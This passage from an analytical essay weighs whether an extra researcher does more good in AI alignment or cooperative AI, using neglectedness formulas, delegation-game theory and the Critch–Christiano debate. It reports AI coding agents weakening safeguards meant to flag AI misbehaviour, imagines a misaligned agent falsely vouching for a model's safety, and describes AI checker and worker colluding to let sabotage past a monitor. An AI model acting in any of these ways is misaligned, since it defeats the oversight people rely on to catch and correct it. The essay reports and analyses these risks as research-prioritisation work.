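neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person. One more person in a field of *N* people raises its effort by 100/*N* per cent, so:

value of one more person = importance × tractability × 100/*N*

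Suppose that in each field 10% more effort would solve another 1% of its problem. A newcomer to a field of 25 researchers increases its effort by 4% and so solves 0.4% of its problem. A newcomer to a field of 600 increases its effort by 0.17% and solves 0.017%.

### Why a newcomer's value might fall as 1/N

To compare fields of very different sizes, one also has to know whether a 10% increase achieves as much in a field of 600 as in a field of 25. It does if returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. With *G* for the good done and *a* and *b* for constants:

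*G* = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The good done by one more person is the slope of this curve:

d*G*/d*N* = *a*/*N*

Here *a* is importance times tractability. Someone who joins a field twice as large does half as much good.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a similar formula by assuming that we don't know how hard a problem is. Elsewhere he gives the example of building an economically efficient fusion reactor. Someone who has no idea whether this will take a hundred researcher-years or a million might give every doubling of effort the same chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years is then as likely to solve the problem as going from 10,000 to 20,000, with a hundredth of the added effort.

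*Part 4* of a series on setting research priorities (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extends the argument from single problems to whole fields of varied problems. It calls the result the law of logarithmic returns and supports it with data on drug approvals, experience curves in industry and past progress in research. Neither alignment nor cooperative AI has a long enough record to test the law. Alignment also lacks a measure of progress as clear as drug approvals, since nobody can yet measure what percentage of the problem researchers have solved.

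Other curves are possible. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a forum post, notes that Coefficient Giving treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but for GiveWell, which recommends charities, it used a curve on which returns diminish more slowly. On that curve, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending raised to the power 0.375, so doubling the budget lowers that value by about a quarter, compared with a half under logarithmic returns.

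Returns can also diminish faster than the logarithmic rule implies. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a search in which some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others. In such a search, total progress approaches a ceiling even if insights add together. The post also points out that the familiar explanation, that people pick the low-hanging fruit first, largely assumes the diminishing returns it is supposed to explain.

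### 600 people against 25

Take 600 people in alignment and 25 in cooperative AI, which are close to the earlier counts for alignment defined widely and cooperative AI defined narrowly. If *a* is the same for both fields, the ratio of the two newcomers' value is:

(*a*/25) ÷ (*a*/600) = 600/25 = 24

(The exact figure for adding one whole person, rather than a tiny fraction of one, is 23.6.) One more researcher would therefore be equally valuable in either field if cooperative AI's importance multiplied by its tractability were only 1/24, or about 4%, of alignment's. A funder who thought cooperative AI was a tenth as important as alignment and equally tractable would still prefer to fund the cooperative AI researcher.

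Now suppose that the good done is proportional to the square root of *N*, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. The slope is then proportional to 1/√*N*, and the ratio becomes:

√600 ÷ √25 = √24 ≈ 4.9

The break-even point rises from 4% to about 20%. The wider count of 65 people in cooperative AI lowers the ratio again.

| Value of the next person falls as | 600 against 25 | 600 against 65 |
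|---|---|---|
| 1/*N* (logarithmic returns) | 24 | 9.2 |
| 1/√*N* (returns proportional to the square root) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 1/*N*^0.375 (the GiveWell curve) | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The last row borrows a curve for health charities, so it only illustrates how much the choice of curve matters. On the square-root curve, a 10% increase solves more of the problem in a large field than in a small one, so tractability as 80,000 Hours defines it depends on the field's size. When returns aren't logarithmic, "equal tractability" therefore has to mean that the fields would make equal progress if they were the same size.

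All these figures depend on the assumptions that the two fields follow the same curve and that returns diminish from the start. They also depend on this year's headcount being a fair measure of all the effort that counts, and on researchers being equally good. Finally, the newcomer must really add one person to the field, and neither field's results can help the other. Each of these assumptions is doubtful, and most of the likely corrections make the ratio smaller.

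### When a field is too small

A new field needs people to review papers, build shared test environments and train students before anyone in it can work efficiently. Until then, each added researcher may contribute more than the last. The EA Forum's entry on neglectedness cites a 2020 post by Saulius Šimčikas, who argued that a cause can be too neglected. Neglect usually raises the value of working on a problem, but it may not when almost nobody works on it.

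Collaboration pulls against diminishing returns, because a newcomer to a larger field has more people to exchange ideas with. A newcomer to cooperative AI's 25 researchers adds 25 possible pairs, while a newcomer to alignment's 600 adds 600. If all the value of research came from pairs of people exchanging ideas, one more person would be worth 24 times as much in alignment as in cooperative AI, exactly the reverse of the earlier result. The real effect must be far weaker, because nobody collaborates with 600 colleagues.

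With increasing returns, people who join a field together also add more than the sum of what each would add alone. If a field achieves little until it has 40 people, one newcomer to a field of 25 changes almost nothing, while 15 who arrive together change a great deal. This would support a large coordinated grant, such as the joint call of June 2026, but would give any one person only a weak reason to switch careers.

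Cooperative AI is probably past the hardest part of this stage, because it already has a foundation, a summer school and PhD fellowships. But it seems short of supervisors, so an experienced researcher who can train others may be worth several beginners. A beginner without a supervisor may be worth much less than the formula implies.

### Effort already spent

The logarithmic argument concerns all the effort that has gone into a problem, while a headcount covers one year. If alignment grew by 21% a year to reach 600 people, as on McAleese's curve, it has received roughly 3,100 researcher-years of work. If cooperative AI grew at the same rate to reach 25 people, it has received about 130, so the ratio of total effort is 24, the same as the ratio of headcounts.

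But economists and game theorists studied bargaining, auctions and commitment long before anyone spoke of cooperative AI. If 1,000 researcher-years of that work are useful for AI systems, the ratio falls below 3. If 3,000 are, it disappears:

3,100 ÷ (130 + 3,000) ≈ 1

Three thousand researcher-years is not much for an academic discipline. A hundred people would produce that much in 30 years, as would 500 people if only a fifth of their work were relevant.

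Alignment also inherited work from statistics, control theory and research on human preferences, so a fair comparison would add some of that work to its total too. Past work makes a new researcher less valuable where it has already solved the easy problems, but more valuable where it has supplied tools for the hard ones. For example, a theorem about when two parties can trust each other's promises may save a researcher years and make the next step possible. Cooperative AI probably has both kinds of topic. Two-player bargaining with known payoffs is crowded, while bargaining between agents that exist in thousands of copies and can inspect each other's code has had far less attention.

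An analyst could count the economists in *N*, or leave them out and lower the tractability score because the easy results are gone. Doing both would penalise the field twice. *Review of ITN Critiques* (DirectedEvolution, 2019), a pseudonymous forum user's summary of objections, includes this risk of double counting.

The value of one more researcher also depends on future work, though whether others will do that work is a separate question. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) recommends favouring early work and risks that might arrive early, other things being equal, partly because he expects more people to work on the risks later. Each person now preparing for serious conflict between AI agents will matter a great deal if it arrives in three years, because only a few people will have prepared by then, and less if it arrives in twenty, because many more will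 have.

### Unequal skill, and who gets the job

Suppose that 500 of the 600 people in alignment do work only a tenth as valuable as that of the other 100. The field then has the equivalent of 150 people:

100 + 500 × 0.1 = 150

The ratio then falls from 24 to 6. People who think most of the alignment community works on side issues hold roughly this view. But if the same standard leaves only ten of cooperative AI's 25 people as full contributors, and the other 15 also count for a tenth each, the field's equivalent headcount is 11.5 and the ratio rises to 13.

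Someone who takes an existing job may also not add a researcher to the field. If an organisation has money for one post and would otherwise have hired the runner-up, the new employee adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done in the post. The runner-up may also do something useful elsewhere, which makes the calculation harder. The formula fits best when a person brings their own funding, when an employer can't fill a post, or when a good applicant persuades a funder to create a new one. Alignment has a shortage of people for promising projects, so a strong researcher may add to the field despite its large headcount.

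Personal fit alone can settle the choice. On the square-root curve, someone who would be five times as productive in alignment should choose alignment even at a headcount ratio of 24. If cooperative AI has 65 people, being three times as productive is enough. It is easy to imagine gaps of that size for an engineer who has spent four years training language models and would have to prove theorems about auctions in cooperative AI. A 24-fold gap is much harder to imagine for anyone who could get work in both fields.

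A student whose talents aren't yet fixed can learn either subject and may not know which suits them. For that student, a small field has an advantage that the formula leaves out. A few months of work on a little-studied problem can show other people whether it is tractable, which the six-hundredth person in a field rarely does.

### Results that help both fields

Some alignment research helps with cooperation. A reliable way to inspect a model's internals could let one company check whether another company's agent intends to keep its promise. Training a model to be honest with its user might also make it honest with other agents, but this isn't guaranteed, because a negotiator can be honest with its client and still bluff the other side.

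Even a little spillover changes the result. Suppose one twentieth of each alignment researcher's work also counts as work on cooperation, and the other way round. The 600 people in alignment then supply the equivalent of 30 cooperation researchers, which brings that field's effective size to 55. An alignment newcomer also does some good in the thinly staffed field. With logarithmic returns and equal importance and tractability, and with *a* set to 1, the sums are:

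cooperation newcomer: 1/55 + 0.05 × 1/601 ≈ 0.0183

alignment newcomer: 1/601 + 0.05 × 1/55 ≈ 0.0026

The ratio drops from 24 to 7, then to about 4 if a tenth of the work spills over. Nobody has measured the share that does, and it surely varies by topic, but even a small share of a large field's work can make up a good part of the effort in a small field.

Success in one field can also determine how much success in the other is worth. Suppose a good outcome requires both well-aligned systems and the avoidance of ruinous conflict between them, and that the two are independent:

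chance of a good outcome = chance that alignment succeeds × chance that cooperation succeeds

If alignment has a 50% chance of success and cooperation has a 90% chance, one percentage point of progress on alignment raises the chance that both succeed by 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 points for the same progress on cooperation. Someone more worried about conflict than misalignment would use different numbers and might find that progress on cooperation adds more.

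### Small because unpromising

A field may be small because capable people looked at it and left, in which case a low headcount is evidence against joining. Suppose there is an even chance that cooperative AI matches alignment in importance times tractability and an even chance that work on it is worthless. The expected ratio then falls only from 24 to 12. To cancel the advantage completely, the chance that cooperative AI matches alignment would have to be about 4%. If the starting ratio is 3, however, a one-in-three chance is enough to cancel it, and a sceptic could easily put the chance that low.

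The small number of cooperative AI researchers is only weak evidence that the field is unpromising. The field got its name in 2020, so many people who never worked on it had probably never heard of it, let alone rejected it. Scientists also choose topics partly for jobs, salaries and reputation.

The expert ratings are more direct evidence, but they are hard to put into the formula. O'Brien and colleagues' average promise score for the three "cooperative AI" areas is 85% of the average for the seven alignment areas. If the scores are read as importance times tractability, that is far above the 4% that cooperative AI needs to break even with logarithmic returns. But a step from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale has no fixed value in lives or dollars. The scores also partly reflect crowding already, so multiplying them by 24 would count crowding twice.

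### Is neglectedness worth estimating at all?

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, describes neglectedness as a heuristic for judging how much difference a person could make. Under certain idealised definitions, multiplying it by the other two factors gives exactly the expected value of the work. But under those definitions neglectedness is no longer a quick rule of thumb, and Oesterheld doubts that people use the factors that way in practice.

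The comparison between alignment and cooperative AI supports his point. To use the formula, we have to estimate what share of the problem 10% more effort would solve. Hendrycks and Woodside's low tractability rating for cooperative AI reflects how hard they found the research, which is what most people mean by tractability. But the rating isn't a percentage, so multiplying it by 100/*N* would be incorrect.

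Some critics of the framework would drop neglectedness as a separate step. Anyone who knows what share of a problem 10% more effort would solve, and what that effort would cost, can already work out what the next dollar will do, so a separate estimate of neglectedness adds nothing. For example, an engineer can compare the cost of an asteroid deflection system with the deaths it would prevent without knowing how many people already study asteroids. A direct estimate also doesn't require assuming that returns diminish.

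The usual reply is that direct estimates are harder to make. Few people could say what share of the alignment problem another $1,000 would solve, but more would guess at what doubling the field would achieve. Splitting the question into three also makes errors easier to find, because other people can check the headcount and argue separately about importance. A rough rule is useful for scanning dozens of possible causes, even if it is often wrong. It is harder to defend when a donor or student is choosing between two fields and has time to study both in detail.

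Critics have also proposed a compromise that gives neglectedness a smaller role. The analyst first ranks problems by importance relative to current effort, then asks whether other factors that affect progress, such as opposition and commercial incentives, would differ enough between equally crowded problems to overturn the ranking. Here, alignment with only 25 researchers would have to make progress 24 times as fast as cooperative AI. It probably wouldn't, though it might well be three times as fast, since a single model is much easier to test than a society of agents. This method gives a ranking but no precise multiple, which suits the quality of the evidence.

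A more awkward objection is that anyone can make a field look neglected by defining it more narrowly. Splitting cooperative AI into bargaining and commitment, with 12 or 13 people each, seems to double the value of a newcomer. If the field is defined as one unstudied type of auction, *N* is zero and the formula gives an infinite value.

The zero is less of a problem than it looks. The formula is for additions that are small compared with what a field already has, and one person in 25 is small enough. The answer to arbitrary splitting is to split the importance as well. Half the problem with half the people gives:

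(importance/2) ÷ (*N*/2) = importance/*N*

The result is then the same wherever we draw the line between the fields, provided the parts are equally promising. But this reply raises a problem for the worked example, which assumed that cooperative AI as a whole is as important as alignment as a whole. If alignment is 24 separate problems, each as important as cooperative AI and each with 25 people, one more researcher does equal good in either field. The headcount of 600 covers the many problems in technical safety, so anyone who uses it should count the importance of all that work, not only of making one system do what its user wants.

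*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes counting the people who work on a particular solution instead of everyone who works on the problem. This count is more useful to a researcher than a comparison of whole fields, because researchers work on particular projects. Someone might be choosing between an alignment agenda with ten people and a cooperation project that three companies are about to fund. The ten-person agenda isn't necessarily the better choice, since it may solve only a small part of the problem, but the choice between projects can matter more than the choice between fields.

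The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't mention multiplying the three factors when it describes how it uses them. It also tries to leave room for curiosity and luck, because it expects scientific progress to be hard to predict.

### When AI does part of the research

A headcount measures effort well only if people do most of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how far coding agents have changed that inside the company. In October 2026, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

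The agents are also busy. They ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported. This doesn't make each researcher equal to 6.7 people, because running time includes failed attempts and work of little value. A survey of 101 people gives another clue. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If the remaining 60% with agents match the full team without them, each person who has agents is worth about 1.7 who don't:

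1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7

People who use the tools every day gave that figure in answer to a hypothetical question, so it may be too high or too low.

How much this affects the comparison depends on whether agents multiply what people do or replace them. Suppose they multiply each researcher's output by *m*. With logarithmic returns:

*G* = *a* ln(*mN*) + *b*, so d*G*/d*N* = *a*/*N*

On the logarithmic curve, the ratio of the value of one more cooperation researcher to that of one more alignment researcher stays at 24, even if alignment researchers have much better agents. A newcomer with agents does more work, but so does everyone else in the field, so the proportional increase is the same as before. On the square-root curve, the ratio falls from 4.9 to 3.8 if each alignment researcher with agents does the work of 1.7 people and each cooperation researcher does the work of one.

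Agents that can run projects with little supervision would change the result much more, because the amount of research would also depend on how many agents each field can afford. Suppose agents do work equal to that of 600 researchers in each field. Alignment would then have an effective size of 1,200 and cooperative AI one of 625, so another person would be worth only 1.9 times as much in cooperative AI as in alignment. If alignment alone had those agents, the ratio would be 48. If cooperative AI alone had them, it would be just under 1. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same human headcounts could go with very different ratios.

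Money and computing power would then be better measures of neglect than the number of researchers. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's Oxford grant paid roughly $106,000 per researcher-year, enough for 44 days of such use. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and an academic might need far fewer agents. Even so, a field that depends on small grants could fall behind quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the value of the agents OpenAI's researchers use had recently been growing at that rate.

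Headcounts also go out of date faster. OpenAI's tally of contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The tally is a proxy for where people directed their effort, and it doesn't show how much of the growth came from agents. Even so, McAleese's September 2025 estimate of 15 people for OpenAI is a poor guide to the company's current output.

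### Which field is easier to hand to AI?

Any answer is conjecture, because no study has compared the two fields. The OpenAI results offer some hints. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Success evidently depends a lot on the kind of task, and both fields contain many kinds.

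Much alignment research is experimental work on models, such as training them, testing them and looking for the causes of failures. AI companies have the models, the computers and a commercial reason to automate these steps. This suggests that AI agents will increase the output of alignment research sooner than that of cooperative AI research, however hard alignment's deepest problems are.

A large part of cooperative AI is mathematics, where AI has become very strong. The mathematical results OpenAI released in October included machine-readable versions of many proofs. A claim that a certain set of rules leads self-interested agents to a fair result is often a theorem, and a computer can check its proof. Researchers can also simulate large numbers of negotiations with few resources. If the hard part of cooperative AI turns out to be proving theorems, 25 people with good AI agents could do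 work that would once have needed hundreds.

It probably isn't the only hard part. Someone still has to decide whether a game resembles the situation that two companies' agents will face, and whether the people affected would accept the outcome. OpenAI's interviewees still complained about their agents' research judgement. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, judged that AI assistance probably caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. But The Rundown AI notes that METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, and such gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals, which is common in both fields.

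Alignment has an extra problem, because the AI systems doing the research may themselves need aligning. According to an OpenAI incident report from October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A human can check an agent's proof about bargaining without trusting the agent, but checking its claim that a new model is safe is much harder, since a misaligned agent might make the same claim. People may therefore remain the limiting factor in the parts of alignment where trust matters most, even after agents take over most routine experiments.

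## Whether aligned AI systems would still fail to cooperate

The ratios in the previous section mostly assume that cooperation research matters as much as alignment research. It matters far less if well-aligned AI systems would learn to cooperate by themselves, because then a field of 25 people would not be too small. But alignment doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two agents that serve their users perfectly can leave both users worse off, and in experiments published in 2026, groups of models often did worse than one model working alone. It is less clear whether anyone needs to prepare for this now, because an assistant that shares its user's goals also has good reason to look for deals that help the user.

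### Two loyal agents and one well

Two neighbouring farmers draw water from the same well, and an AI agent controls each farmer's pump. Each agent pursues exactly its farmer's goal, the highest income from this year's crop. Heavy pumping helps the farm that does it but lowers the water level for both. The table shows each farm's income in thousands of dollars.

| | B pumps lightly | B pumps heavily |
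|---|---|---|
| **A pumps lightly** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| **A pumps heavily** | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If B pumps lightly, A's agent can earn 80 by pumping heavily or 60 by pumping lightly. If B pumps heavily, A's agent can earn 30 by pumping heavily or 20 by pumping lightly. Heavy pumping earns more either way. B's agent faces the same choice, so both pump heavily and each farmer earns 30, although each would have earned 60 if both had pumped lightly.

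This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the games Baumann's learning agents played. Aligning the agents better wouldn't help, because neither has made a mistake or put anything ahead of its farmer's interests. A farmer who ran the pump and cared only about this year's income would do the same.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose each farm earns 100 if both pump lightly and 1 if both pump heavily, while a farm that pumps heavily alone earns 101 and leaves its neighbour with nothing. Each farm still earns 1 more by pumping heavily, whatever the other does, but if both pump heavily, each earns 99 less than if both had pumped lightly.

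There are well-known ways out. With the original payoffs, the farmers could sign a contract that fines heavy pumping 25. It would then earn 55 instead of 60 against a light pumper, and 5 instead of 20 against a heavy one, so both agents would pump lightly. Repetition can also work. Suppose each agent pumps lightly until the other cheats, and heavily ever after. Cheating gains 20 once and loses 30 in every later year. If *p* is the chance that each year is followed by another, light pumping pays when:

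60/(1 − *p*) ≥ 80 + 30*p*/(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 0.4

A competent assistant would know all this, and a loyal one would tell its farmer. The example therefore shows only that loyalty isn't enough to guarantee cooperation. Whether loyal assistants would fail to cooperate depends on their ability to observe each other's pumping and make agreements that hold.

### How joint welfare depends on alignment and cooperation

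Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, worked out the general mathematics. In a delegation game, each person hands every decision to one AI agent, and the agents then deal with each other. An agent may value outcomes differently from its user. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe how well things are set up:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its user's. The calculation first puts both on a common scale, because doubling every score changes nobody's preferences.
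- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to the best possible reply to what the others are doing.
- **Collective alignment** is how far the agents want the same things as each other.
- **Collective capability**, or *CC*, is how much of the possible joint gain the agents achieve. For agents that make no individual mistakes, the starting point is the worst equilibrium, meaning the worst outcome in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

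On the farms, the worst equilibrium gives an average income of 30 and the best joint outcome gives 60. Agents that average 45 are halfway between the two, so their *CC* is 0.5.

The main theorem puts an upper limit on *L*, the amount by which the users' average payoff falls short of the best they could have had:

*L* ≤ *A* + *r*[*E* + (1 − *CC*)(*w*★ − *w*₀)] + *R*

*A* is the loss from misalignment between agents and their users, and it is zero when individual alignment is perfect. *E* is the loss from individual mistakes. *w*★ is the agents' best average payoff, *w*₀ is their payoff in the worst equilibrium, and *r* converts the agents' units into the users'. *R* is a remainder that disappears if the conversion is the same for every user. With loyal and competent agents on the farms, *A*, *E* and *R* are zero and *r* is 1, which leaves:

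*L* ≤ (1 − *CC*)(60 − 30)

The farmers can lose up to 30 each if the agents don't cooperate at all, up to 15 if *CC* is 0.5, and nothing if it is 1.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so *CC* can take any value even when alignment is perfect. In the worst cases, agents with perfect individual alignment and capability still lose their users almost the full difference between the best and worst payoffs they could imagine. In the second version of the farm game, the loss is 99 out of a range of 101.

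Even perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents may not produce the highest total for their users, because they may give some users more weight than others. Suppose A's agent scores every dollar as ten points and B's agent scores it as one. Each still ranks the outcomes as its farmer does. But if the agents maximise their combined points, A pumps heavily and B lightly, which scores 820 points compared with 660 if both pump lightly. The farmers' total income falls from 120 to 100, and B earns 20, less than the 30 B would have earned under open rivalry. This kind of cooperation needs a fair way to compare what different people want, and you can't get one by making each agent loyal to one person.

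Sourbut and colleagues simulated random games with about ten outcomes each, holding three of the measures at 0.9 and varying the fourth. The users' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. But random games don't show how often real agents would face a dilemma like the farmers'. The theorem also gives the largest possible loss, which may be far above the usual one.

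A sceptic of cooperative AI can accept all of this mathematics and still disagree with the field's supporters about where cooperative abilities will come from. The theorem takes *CC* as given, but highly capable aligned agents might have a *CC* close to 1 without help from a separate field. Sourbut and colleagues note that agents with better cooperative abilities wouldn't face a true prisoner's dilemma, since a contract or a reliable promise would already have changed the payoffs.

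### Critch's case that alignment isn't enough

Critch argued for work separate from alignment research in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post describes scenarios in which AI causes human extinction although no single system or company is mainly responsible.

In the main story, companies buy software that can do a manager's job. Those that hold back fall behind, so nearly all automate, and within a few years machines have replaced most of their workers. The automated companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow. They also supply people with so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines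 don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending is the same each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where one person can wander off and the rest will still arrive. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, because competition would push another company into its place. He recommends working on both the individual systems and the competitive pressure, and says that both are arguably necessary.

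A shorter story is closer to the farmers' dilemma. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks and immediately retaliates with everything the country has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. A more reliable detector would make this less likely, but so would an agreement between the countries not to retaliate automatically.

Critch worried that hardly anyone combined technical work on extinction risk with technical work on group processes like these. He said many people in multi-agent reinforcement learning already studied group processes, and he welcomed the paper by Dafoe and colleagues as a rare example of work that combined the two subjects.

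### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano replied that misaligned AI seemed to cause most of the harm in the main story. He argued that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate and trade, but it would spend the proceeds on the shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as other companies put into building factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading. People already trade under competitive pressure, and Christiano didn't see why replacing them with aligned AI would make the result worse.

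Critch answered that the boards would give up those conversations. Regular meetings with human directors slow a company down, so each board tells its AI to act without asking. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Each AI follows its instructions, but its decisions gradually drift from what its board would have chosen.

He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He argued that a number very close to 1 may not be close enough, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each of 10,000 decisions has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. This calculation matters only if a single error is disastrous and nobody corrects it, but in Critch's scenario the boards have stopped checking.

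Christiano pointed out that this version of the story strengthens the case for alignment research. If boards accept less alignment in return for speed, then alignment methods that work better and slow development less would let them give up less alignment. Critch conceded that such methods would make the trade-off less tempting. He still thought one more researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could reach the missing agreement, because technology companies already try hard to make their systems do what the companies want.

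They also disagreed about how much a company gains by ignoring human needs. Christiano thought the cost of looking after people would be tiny, even over a very long future. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that companies that aimed only to grow might win early, while the economy was changing fast. Whether they would win depends heavily on how much faster they grow. If two companies start out equal and grow by 12% and 10% a year, the faster one is 1.4 times as large after 20 years. If the faster one grows by 30% instead, it is 28 times as large. Neither Christiano nor Critch had an estimate of the real difference.

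Christiano's other reply, in comments on Critch's 2020 scores, applies to cooperative AI more generally. He wrote that alignment might help people build AI systems that negotiate for them or draft agreements, and that existing institutions would also have aligned AI to help them coordinate. In the farm example, each farmer's assistant would suggest the contract, work out a fair fine and find a way to monitor the pumps. Christiano expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among people, so he preferred work on existing human institutions to multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Someone who shares this view could think cooperation is very important without wanting more cooperative AI researchers.

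Critch thought that technical research could also help human institutions, for example through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. He doubted that giving everyone a more loyal assistant would make society safer, since it would increase everyone's power to pursue quarrels as well as deals. Loyal assistants may also help some people more than others. A company can design its agents to work together from the start, while its thousands of customers have separate agents with separate instructions. The customers' agents would have to organise before they could bargain on equal terms.

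Another commenter proposed that once people have aligned AI systems, they could ask those systems to design cooperative ones. The aligned systems would have a reason to agree if they thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same. This is a serious reason to expect less need for human researchers later. The proposal works less well if dangerous conflicts come before the new designs are ready, or if the first generation of agents has already made commitments that it can't undo.

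By the end, the two disagreed less than their arguments suggest. Critch said that the real failure would be a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that avoiding it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said he broadly agreed, although they still disagreed about what junior researchers should work on. A third person asked why anyone would put all their hopes on alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't recommending that, but was asking why someone would think the alternative was much more important even before considering how few people worked on it.

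### Conflict between loyal systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) and two companion posts examine when technical work would help prevent wars, threats and other destructive disputes between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems as capable as people across most tasks.

They give two conditions. First, the systems wouldn't avoid conflict by themselves, either because they lose nothing from it by their own standards or because they aren't capable enough to avoid it. Second, either alignment isn't enough to prevent conflicts that the human overseers would reject, or those conflicts can be made less likely even without alignment. If alignment were both sufficient and necessary, separate research would add little.

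The posts call a conflict costly if every agent would have preferred some other available outcome. Such conflicts can happen between rational agents that serve their users well. Suppose two agents both claim an asset worth 100 to each user, and a fight would cost each side 20. Each agent has private evidence that makes it 75% sure of winning, so each expects 75 − 20 = 55 from fighting. A settlement would have to give each side at least 55, or 110 in total, but there is only 100 to share. They fight, and the winner ends up with 80 while the loser is down 20. Both would have preferred to split the asset without fighting, with 90 going to the winner and 10 to the loser.

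If the agents showed each other their evidence, they would probably agree on the odds and settle. But an agent may have good reason to keep its evidence secret, for example if it concerns a weakness that the other side could repair once it knew. Being able to make binding promises doesn't always help either. An agent can gain by committing first to a tough demand, since the other side then does best to give in. If both commit to taking 70 of the 100 before either learns what the other has done, neither can back down. An agent that consulted its user first might commit too late, so even a loyal agent might commit without asking.

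The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that consulting human overseers would always prevent a catastrophic decision. It also considers cases where an aligned system is bad at cooperating or misunderstands what its overseers want from a negotiation. For example, a user who asks for the best possible deal may not have thought about how much risk of the negotiation failing they would accept.

The Center concedes that alignment would address many causes of conflict. For example, a system that learns a preference for conflict from its training data, against its developers' intentions, is misaligned. The Center also takes seriously the proposal to leave conflict prevention to aligned AI. The remaining argument for human research is strongest for commitments that AI systems might make early and quickly, and weakest for disputes that leave time to ask for advice. Nobody has a good estimate of how common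 such commitments will be.

### Failures of coordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts possible failures in groups of AI systems into three types. Hammond, the foundation's research director, explained this classification in a talk before the report was finished.

| Type of failure | What happens | Would loyal agents still be at risk? |
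|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal don't manage to work together | Yes, if they can't predict or understand each other |
| Conflict | Agents whose goals partly differ miss an outcome that all would prefer | Yes, as on the farms |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people don't want them to | Less against their own users, but still against outsiders |

The last column applies the objection from alignment to each type. Alignment helps most against collusion, since an agent that secretly works with another against its own user isn't loyal. But two shops' pricing agents could collude to keep prices high while loyally serving their owners, and customers would pay more.

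The report also lists seven risk factors, including unequal information, lack of trust and selection pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others. In the earlier talk, also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) said that several of these factors often act together. Unequal information might start a conflict, unstable dynamics might escalate it, and the two sides might then fail to agree a truce because neither can trust the other to keep it.

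Hammond acknowledged that these risks aren't unique to AI, which partly supports Christiano's view that AI systems will face much the same problems as people. They disagree about how much the differences matter. Hammond argued that the risks often take another form when AI is involved. For example, thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, and two agents can escalate a dispute before a mediator has time to respond.

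### When better cooperation would be a danger

Helping misaligned systems cooperate could make things worse. In a delegation game, a higher *CC* raises the agents' payoffs but helps the users only to the extent that the agents' goals match theirs.

Poor cooperation between AI systems can be part of what keeps a company safe. Suppose a company uses one AI system to check another's work, and an honest checker catches 90% of attempts at sabotage. If the two systems learn to cooperate against the company, every attempt gets through instead of one in ten.

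Christiano's basic argument for alignment research also supports putting alignment first. AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, and the more competent they are, the more harm this would do. Giving developers better control over what their systems try to do reduces that risk directly. But it doesn't follow that cooperation research should wait until alignment is finished. Some of it is about how to detect and prevent collusion, and the foundation already tries to avoid funding skills that would help agents threaten each other. The argument does count against work that only makes any group of agents better at acting together.

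### Experiments with one owner's team

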